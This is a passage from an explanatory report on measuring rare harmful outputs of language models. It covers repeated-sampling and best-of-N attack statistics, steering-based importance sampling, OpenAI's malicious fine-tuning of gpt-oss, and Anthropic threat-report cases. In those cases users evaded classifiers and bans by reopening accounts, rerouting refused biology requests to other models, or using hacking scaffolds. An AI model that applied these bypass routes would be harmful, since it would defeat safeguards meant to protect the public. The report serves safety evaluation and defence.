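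Researchers could test for masking more directly by taking a model hardened by latent adversarial training and attacking its internals with no limit on the attack's size, both on single requests and in the middle of long conversations. They could also measure whether the model still represents a request as harmful when a human attacker finally gets an answer. If that representation has faded, the attacker has probably exploited the same weakness as many single-turn jailbreaks. If it is still strong, the model has failed at a later step, and the developer needs an internal attack that targets that step.

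## Estimating rare failures from repeated sampling and activations

Testers can send real prompts many times and count the failures, which avoids the question of whether an internal attack and a prompt exploit the same weakness. This estimates how often a model fails, not the worst it can do. The two are related because a model that answers billions of queries a day will show even very rare failures. Like internal attacks, some newer methods use activations, but they use them to estimate the probability of failure.

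### Repeating the same prompt

Sampling a model repeatedly is like testing a washing machine by running it all day, since each use is ordinary and only the number of uses increases. The method works better for models than for toasters, because a model's weights don't change between answers and it doesn't need time to cool down.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) takes this idea and much of its vocabulary from reliability engineering. The method sends the same prompts repeatedly and treats each answer as an independent trial that fails with probability p. A shorter companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), defines reliability as 1 − p. Over Q queries, the expected number of failures is Q × p.

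Small failure rates take many trials to detect. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is 0.999^n, so a tester needs about 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark, with up to 100 answers per prompt. GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8 percent of the time, but most of those failures were gibberish, and only 1.3 percent of all its answers were harmful. For Gemma 3N, a smaller model, 5.4 percent of answers were harmful, and the failure rate rose to 19.5 percent when answers that failed to refuse also counted. Gemma failed 2.5, 4 or 11 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the definition of failure.

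Broadwater also varies the model's "temperature" as a stress, by analogy with heat in tests of electronics. A model gives every possible next token a score and picks each token with probability proportional to

exp(score / temperature).

At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick another token. The formula has the same exponential shape as the Arrhenius formula, and for a single token it gives an acceleration factor. Suppose a model is choosing between "Sorry" and "Sure", and "Sorry" scores 4 points more. It will pick "Sure" 1.8 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 0.03 percent of the time at 0.5, so the factor is about 54.

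Whole answers are less predictable because they contain hundreds of tokens with different gaps between the scores. A higher temperature also makes a bad answer less likely when it is the model's most likely answer. In a calibration run, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 7.6 percent at temperature 1, a factor of only 1.4. In the main comparison, the failure rates of three of the four models hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8 percent to 3 percent. More stress reduced failures in that model, as higher humidity does in products that fail by drying out.

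Temperature is worth varying because people run models at 0.5 or 0.8, but these results don't support using the failure rate at one temperature to predict the rate at another. The choice of prompts mattered more than temperature, since Gemma failed 3.5 times as often on the main set as on the calibration set at the same temperature.

Repeating a prompt also adds little information at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.9, 9,000 answers to 90 prompts give only about as much information as 100 independent answers, by the formula used earlier for checkpoints from one training run. Broadwater acknowledges that assuming independence is an approximation and can make the uncertainty look too small.

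### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Attackers can also repeat a request, and they need only one success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses results from n attempts to predict what share of harmful requests an attacker will get answered within a larger number of attempts, N.

The obvious method is to take each request's observed success rate, θ, and calculate the chance of at least one success in N attempts:

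1 − (1 − θ)^N.

This treats any request that never succeeded in the test as one that can never succeed. But a request that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has an 82 percent chance of failing every time in 100 attempts, and only a 14 percent chance of failing every time in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. This allows for the problem that ruled out a single acceleration factor for attempts, namely that some requests are much harder to break than others. They choose the parameters that best fit the number of successes on each request, then predict

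share broken in N attempts = 1 − (share unbroken after n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 60 percent of requests within 100 attempts at each. If α is 0.3, the share without a success halves from 40 to 20 percent by 1,000 attempts, so the attacker succeeds on 80 percent of requests. If α is 0.6, the attacker succeeds on 90 percent. A small α means many requests have per-attempt success rates close to zero, so extra attempts add successes more slowly.

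To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 159 harmful requests and two judges. When they used 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, they were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Nine of their 12 predictions were too low, so a conservative estimate would need an added margin. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5 percent when the true figure was 88.6.

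The experiments also show why a single attempt is a poor basis for ranking attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalisation did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By the fifteenth attempt, the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6 percent of requests, compared with 75.2 percent for ADV-LLM.

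A tenfold extrapolation is about what Evans considered reasonable for physical products. Going much further would be riskier, partly because a beta distribution gives every request some chance of success. The predicted success rate therefore always approaches 100 percent with enough attempts, even if some requests can never succeed. Feng and colleagues also warn that α is specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. The curve describes an attacker who keeps repeating the same method, and is of little use for predicting the success of one who switches to a better method after 50 attempts.

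### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

A developer may test a model on only 1,000 prompts but expect users to send 100,000 after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to forecast how dangerous the worst of those 100,000 prompts will be.

They call the chance that a particular prompt produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert each p to a score,

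score = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend it to the number of prompts they expect, and convert the result back to a probability.

In practice, each tenfold increase in prompts moves the exponent of the highest probability closer to zero by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the highest probability is 10^−2.67 among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78 among 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then succeed about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the worst of the 1,000 tested.

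Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't refuse requests, wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

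Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. With only ten data points, an unlucky sample can tilt the line a lot.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one exact harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that a correct answer would contain. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts.

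Failures can also accumulate without any single dangerous prompt. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with searching for failures by optimising prompts or fine-tuning the model. A search can find failures too rare to happen in practice, or miss real ones because it uses the wrong attack or stops too early. These errors correspond roughly to the access gain and the search shortfall. Forecasting avoids both, but it assumes that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. The study did not cover attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's answers.

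### Steering a model and then correcting for it

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers for every prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use an internal attack to reduce the number of answers needed. Their method, a form of importance sampling, is to steer a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and then correct the estimate for the steering.

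The correction works because a tester who has the weights can calculate exactly how likely each model is to produce any given text. If the original model would produce an answer with probability p and the steered copy with probability q, that answer counts for p/q instead of 1:

estimated failure rate = average of (p/q if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0).

For example, suppose the original model has only one harmful answer to a prompt and gives it with probability 0.0001. The steered copy gives the same answer with probability 0.2. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts for 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. These add up to 0.05, and dividing by all 500 answers gives 0.0001, the correct rate. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

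The tester can calculate the acceleration factor q/p, here 2,000, separately for each answer, whereas engineers who heat a chip have to estimate theirs from a physical model. The correction also removes the main doubt about steering attacks, because the final figure applies to the unaltered model's response to a real prompt.

The method can still give too low an estimate if the steered copy fails differently from the original. If the copy nearly always produces one kind of harmful answer while the original usually produces another, the sample will probably contain none of the original's usual failures. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but can widen this mismatch. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' probabilities, or steer only the first part of each answer, and search for the combination that should give the least noisy estimate. On five models, their estimates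 generally matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many answers.

They also repeated 313 plain harmful requests 10,000 times each. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6 percent with one attempt to 74 percent with 10,000. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it rose from 1 to 27 percent. An attacker who could make 10,000 attempts and recognise a good answer would not need a jailbreak for most of these requests to the Llama model.

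### Estimating a probability without finding an example

All these methods need at least some harmful answers to work from. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask whether a tester could estimate a failure rate without ever finding a failure. They define the problem as follows. Given a model M, a precisely specified distribution of inputs D, and a test C that equals 1 when an output is bad, estimate

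Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for an input x drawn from D,

when the probability is too small for random sampling.

A hash function shows why this might be possible. SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, at about one in 2²⁵⁶. A method that estimates probabilities this way, without searching for an input, would avoid the search shortfall.

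Wu and Hilton studied a much simpler kind of output than harmful answers. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular rare token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs.

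One family of methods uses importance sampling on the inputs, which means searching for inputs that produce the token, sampling them more often than they occur under D, and correcting for the difference. Wu and Hilton adapted one of these methods from GCG. Any attack can be used this way if the tester can calculate how much more often each input occurs under the attack than under D.

The other family, activation extrapolation, records activations or token scores from random inputs and estimates how often more extreme values would occur. The main method splits each activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose a token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent,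 the true probability is 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 would contain six or seven unusual examples of each part but almost certainly none with both. About 43 of the 4.3 billion pairs would have both, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁸.

Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so recombining them can give the wrong probability. Wu and Hilton found that both importance-sampling methods beat recombination, but they had first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone testing a real model wouldn't have those probabilities. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero, which importance sampling gives whenever its search finds nothing.

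### Splitting a tiny probability into larger ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs to test another activation-space method, without that adjustment. It rests on the fact that a rare event is often the last of several less rare ones. If one person in ten reaches the first camp on a mountain, and one in ten of those at each camp reaches the next, then one in ten million reaches the seventh:

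0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷.

Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁷ directly would take tens of millions of climbers. Measuring each stage's probability of 0.1 takes perhaps a few hundred, as long as each camp always has enough people to start the next stage.

For a language model, the height is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. When this margin reaches zero, the model outputs the target. Parulekar and Liu start by recording 65,536 activations from random inputs, just before the model converts them to token scores. They rescale these activations so that they vary by a similar amount in every direction, then fit a bell-shaped distribution to them that allows for many extreme values.

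They then take 2,000 of the activations and calculate the margin for each. The program keeps roughly the best 40 percent, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. Many are now identical, so it moves each one in 900 small random steps. It rejects any step that takes the margin below the current threshold, and tends to reject steps towards activations that are unlikely under the fitted distribution. The activations should then be varied and still above the threshold. The program raises the threshold and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies together the shares that survived each round. With 40 percent surviving each time, a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 rounds instead of seven.

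The importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. Recombination avoided zeros but usually overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method's estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered, and some were thousands of times too low. It also took about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with just over one second for recombination.

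### When underestimates cost more

Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu make that choice explicit with a scoring rule. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

multiplied by q^(α − 2) so that a tenfold error costs about the same for a common event as for a rare one. The tiny constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α, which has nothing to do with the α in Feng and colleagues' formula, sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At 1.5 they cost the same, and above 1.5 underestimates cost more. Ignoring ε, the penalties are:

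| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |

Under this rule, a tester who knew the true probability would still get the lowest penalty by reporting it, so the asymmetry matters only when choosing between imperfect estimates. The next table shows the average penalties for the two activation-space methods. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only for the same α.

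| Model | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting performs best or nearly ties when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. When underestimates are penalized more, recombination performs best on all three models because its estimates tend to be too high. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α between 3 and 6, which favours caution even more strongly.

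Recombination tends to overestimate probabilities, but not always. When α is 2, estimating a one-in-a-billion event as certain adds a penalty of only about 20, so average penalties in the hundreds or thousands must come from severe underestimates. On the two-layer model, hexadecimal inputs account for about 90 percent of both methods' penalties. A tester who relied on recombination to err high would have badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens on those inputs.

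The true probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ happens only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least certain cases, splitting no longer beat recombination consistently at α = 1.5.

### Activations that no text produces

Both activation-space methods share a problem with internal attacks. The sampler can move to an activation that makes the model output the target token even though no text would produce that activation. Parulekar and Liu try to reduce the problem by keeping the sampler close to activations from real inputs, but they call it a fundamental limitation.

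A probability estimate can be accurate without an exact match, as long as real inputs reach the dangerous region as often as the fitted distribution predicts. If the distribution puts 10⁻⁷ of its probability in a dangerous region that no real input reaches, the tester will report a risk of one in ten million when the true risk is zero.

The estimates can also be too low. When Parulekar and Liu replaced their fitted distribution with an ordinary bell curve, which has fewer extreme values, the estimates for 11 of 12 tokens on hexadecimal inputs were at least 1,000 times too low. With their usual distribution, one of the 12 was. As with the engineers' curves, two distributions can fit the common cases about equally well but give vastly different estimates for the rare ones. An internal attack that found a dangerous activation with no matching text would only overstate the risk, but these estimates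 can overstate or understate it. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are diagnostic evidence and don't certify that a model is safe.

### An average is not an attacker's success rate

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would only describe the average over a fixed distribution of inputs. Suppose a tester draws prompts uniformly at random from a collection of ten billion, of which 1,000 always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. The failure rate is 10⁻⁷, but an attacker who knows one of those 1,000 prompts succeeds every time.

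Small changes in wording can move a request from one case to the other. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the paraphrase most likely to produce one. The second estimate is about 200,000 times the first, though estimates as small as one in a million are rough.

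The average does limit attackers who stay close to the tested distribution. If an attacker uses no prompt more than K times as often as the tester's distribution does, then

attacker's success rate ≤ K × average failure rate.

With an average of 10⁻⁷ and K = 1,000, the attacker succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts. But if the attacker always sends the same prompt from the collection of ten billion, K is ten billion and the formula gives a limit of 1,000, which is useless because no success rate can exceed 1.

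In principle, a tester could account for every attacker by using a distribution that includes every possible prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest this for detecting a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release. If the distribution gave equal weight to all 10¹⁰⁰ strings of twenty tokens, and the model always answered a given prompt the same way, even one harmful prompt would make the failure rate at least 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An estimate reliably below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would therefore rule out any harmful prompt of that length. The smallest probabilities that Wu and Hilton or Parulekar and Liu could check were around 10⁻⁹, in models with at most four layers.

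## Release decisions and the record of real attackers

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful uses, because anyone would be able to fine-tune it after release. OpenAI used the results when deciding to release the model, since an average failure rate would not have been enough to make that decision.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

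*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by OpenAI researchers, assumes an attacker with technical skill, strong reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a compute budget of, say, seven figures in US dollars. It also assumes the attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch.

A seven-figure budget is generous because it could cover the original training run. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Someone with that much money would more likely run short of expertise or data than of money.

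The researchers used two kinds of training. In the first, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which gave them a helpful-only version. In the second, they tried to make it better at dangerous tasks. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on several sets of biology questions, including WMDP's, and on lab protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a program or system to find a hidden string.

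The table compares the biology version with human experts and with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above | below |
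| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that depend on know-how seldom written down | 63% | above | one point above |
| ProtocolQA | The error in a published lab protocol | 54% | below | below |
| TroubleshootingBench | The error in an unpublished lab protocol | 36.4% | below | below |

In the model card, which covers the final release and not the slightly earlier version in the study, o3 leads on Tacit Knowledge too.

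The Gryphon result shows most clearly why OpenAI needed an internal attack. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused the questions, so a tester sending only plain requests would have learned nothing about what the model knew. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss's hacking only within the margin of error on professional-level challenges that the researchers had kept out of training. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The training had no refusals to remove, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

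The researchers also estimated, from a curve fitted to their results, that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. Their standard measure allowed 12. Someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on their own computer could make hundreds of attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed. The same success rate per attempt can therefore mean very different risks, depending on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt.

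OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High capability in either area. Outside reviewers had made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. It declined to run every test with several tries at each step and the best one selected, after its partial experiments suggested that this would gain little.

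These results are lower bounds on what an attacker with the weights could achieve, and the model card describes its hacking scores that way. The researchers note that a better attacker might use more training data, better tools, or extra pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of certain biology data in the original training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without this reduction. The researchers suggest that attackers might gain little by training on more biology. But halving a body of text may leave most of its facts in place, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of adding documents the model has never seen.

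### What the comparisons support

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3. It called this version an upper-bound proxy for what attackers could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting harmful requests into harmless ones. The reasoning is that a jailbreak can at best stop a model from refusing, and a helpful-only model already doesn't refuse. Jailbreaks also tend to make answers worse, as happened when Souly and colleagues translated requests into Scots Gaelic.

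A helpful-only model, which has been trained not to refuse, is usually a good but imperfect proxy for what an attacker could get from the released model. The training that removes refusals could damage an ability, and a skilled attacker's prompt might bring out more of the model's knowledge than the testers' plain question does. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes recovered less of a model's hidden ability than including a password in the prompt did. The proxy is more reliable if testers also give the helpful-only model the best prompts, tools and number of attempts they can. For hacking, OpenAI tested the public version of o3 instead, because it refused only 0.7 percent of the time.

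An upper bound that is cautious for one decision can also be incautious for another. Suppose that on some test the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50, helpful-only o3 scores 55, and the best jailbreaker using the public o3 service gets 35. For deciding whether o3 is safe to serve, 55 is a cautious estimate. But comparing gpt-oss with that 55 suggests that it adds nothing to what attackers already have, when it would raise their score by 15 points, from 35 to 50.

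OpenAI's main argument avoids this problem. The company had judged o3 to be below High, so a less capable model should be below High as well, however hard o3 is to jailbreak. But the results don't show that attackers could already get the same help from o3.

Open models were the better comparison for judging what gpt-oss added, because attackers already had them. OpenAI tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that at least one of them came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests, though gpt-oss was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found in its own tests that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

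OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated the worst they could do. An attacker who fine-tuned a rival could keep the original if the training made it worse, so fine-tuning can't lower the rival's best score. This means gpt-oss's true lead is no larger than the measured one. The omission therefore biases the comparison against OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little, which makes that finding stronger than it would have been if OpenAI had fine-tuned only the rivals.

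### A verdict that has dated

Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. Before then, the main rival was DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step. A judgment about how much risk a release adds therefore depends on when it is made.

Judging each release only against the best model available can also let small increases in risk add up to a large one. If five developers in turn each release a model three points better than the best one available, each release adds little, but attackers end up with a model 15 points better. OpenAI's researchers warned about this and recommended assessing absolute risk as well.

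By late 2026, o3 was no longer a useful marker of the frontier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In biology, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests clearly showed the company's 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can't give the same assurance about its current models.

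If open models are still less than a year behind closed ones, as they were in 2025, the best of them passed o3 some time ago. The Chinese developer Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3 than OpenAI had been with gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then gave a wider group API access, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. The stated reason was the risk of dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve harmless and harmful ends.

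OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b, so its conclusion is not evidence that newer open models are safe. The conclusion could become too optimistic even for gpt-oss-120b, because attackers can combine the old weights with newer tools and training data.

### Testing a model and testing a service

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, attackers have to get past other safeguards besides the model itself. A classifier, a separate program that looks for dangerous content, may block the request or the answer. The developer may also limit how many queries a customer can send and ban users who keep trying to get around these safeguards.

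Suppose a jailbreak prompt gets a harmful answer from the bare model half the time, and a classifier then stops 98 percent of those answers. An attempt now succeeds 1 percent of the time, so an attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of two. If the developer bans an account after ten blocked answers, the chance of success before the ban is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent.

A test of the model alone would greatly overstate what someone with one account could do. But someone with 20 accounts would have a 98 percent chance of success, because they could have 200 answers blocked before their last account was banned. So the value of a ban depends largely on how hard it is to open another account. The calculation assumes that each answer has the same independent chance of getting through, but a classifier might block every request on one topic and miss every request on another.

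Two of Anthropic's biology cases show these safeguards working and failing. In May 2026, the company found a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A tester who measured a helpful-only version of Anthropic's best model would have overestimated the help this researcher could get.

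In the other case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer also rerouted biology requests that Claude would refuse, sending them to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude.

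The classifier stopped Claude from answering these requests, but the scientists could still get an answer from another developer's model. A safeguard on one service can reduce that service's contribution to an attack more than it reduces the risk of the attack.

### What threat reports record

In a threat report, a developer's investigators describe accounts they caught and banned. These reports are the closest thing language models have to the failed units that customers send back to a manufacturer.

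These reports don't give the numbers of attempts and successes that a tester would need to calculate an acceleration factor. In one of Anthropic's cases, a hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. But that success rate depends on the victims' security and the hacker's skill as well as the model, and it doesn't show how often Claude refused.

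In the largest collection, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

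Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but better detection could produce the same pattern. The odds that an account in the sample was medium-risk or higher rose from about 0.5 to 1.28, a factor of roughly 2.5. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times as good at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, the same increase would have appeared with no change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent all the accounts Anthropic banned or those it missed.

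Growth in the size of individual cases is easier to interpret. Anthropic (2025) described a bot for romance scams in its August threat report, and in April 2026 it found an app studio in China using more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people on dating apps. Such growth shows what attackers can now do, but it still doesn't show how often they try or fail.

Threat reports are more useful for checking how safeguards fail. Internal attacks mainly test whether an attacker can make a model stop refusing, which the attackers in several of Anthropic's cases didn't need to do. The dating apps gave Claude instructions that looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and it stayed in character in nearly every exchange that investigators sampled. The biology classifier did little to stop two researchers who were redesigning toxins. Anthropic had built it to stop novices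 from making known weapons, not to block new research that might lead to medicines. In another case, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. The cases are still a problem for a tester who uses only openly harmful requests, because resistance to fine-tuning would not have changed the outcomes. If the safeguard failed, it failed at deciding what counted as harmful.

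Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical of misuse. They would not include an attack in which someone got one dangerous answer with a simple jailbreak, never came back and never attracted attention, though an internal test may be meant to predict that kind of attack.

### What goes uncounted

Open models leave even less of a record, because once people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they ask it or whether they have removed its safeguards. The OpenAI researchers point to several "uncensored" versions of open models that anyone can download, including some of DeepSeek R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards themselves, though highly motivated attackers do.

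Attackers' lack of skill protects less than it seems to because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone. Other users then only need to download a file. Download counts can show how far the file has spread, but not how many downloaders wanted to do harm, since some are researchers and others are tired of refusals.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch misuse of comparable closed services to infer what people do with open models. This can reveal the kinds of misuse to look for, but it's a poor way to estimate how much there is. The chikungunya platform sent requests elsewhere because Claude refused them, so stricter safeguards on a closed service could make misuse appear to fall there while it grew on other models. Anthropic can sometimes see that a user is also running another model. One user in China,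 who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, but someone who used only the self-hosted model would not have appeared in Anthropic's report.

A public jailbreak bounty can supply the number of attempts, which threat reports lack. A developer offers a prize for breaking a guarded model and records how long people spend trying. Suppose participants spend 3,000 hours without success. If successes came at random at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours, there would have been a 95 percent chance of at least one, so the true rate is probably lower. If an internal attack breaks the same model in an hour on the same questions, the acceleration factor is probably above 1,000.

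Even then, the factor would describe the participants, not real attackers. Participants work for a prize on questions somebody else chose, and they don't risk arrest. Anyone who has a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret. The factor would also collapse once somebody published a working method.

### Attackers with more than the tester had

Testing the model alone can also understate the risk, for both closed and open models. The clearest reason is that attackers build software around the model. In Guru and colleagues' study, a group that Anthropic had caught spying on governments and companies got the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 hacking techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. It differed from other users in its scaffolding, the software that let Claude run hacking tools, look at the results and choose the next step without waiting for a person.

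Attackers no longer have to build all their own software for directing a model through an attack, since free programs such as PentAGI provide much of it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with fairly basic tools, and its researchers cite studies in which models did better when software helped them keep track of a long task and delegate parts of it. Such software could raise the risk from a released model without anyone changing its weights.

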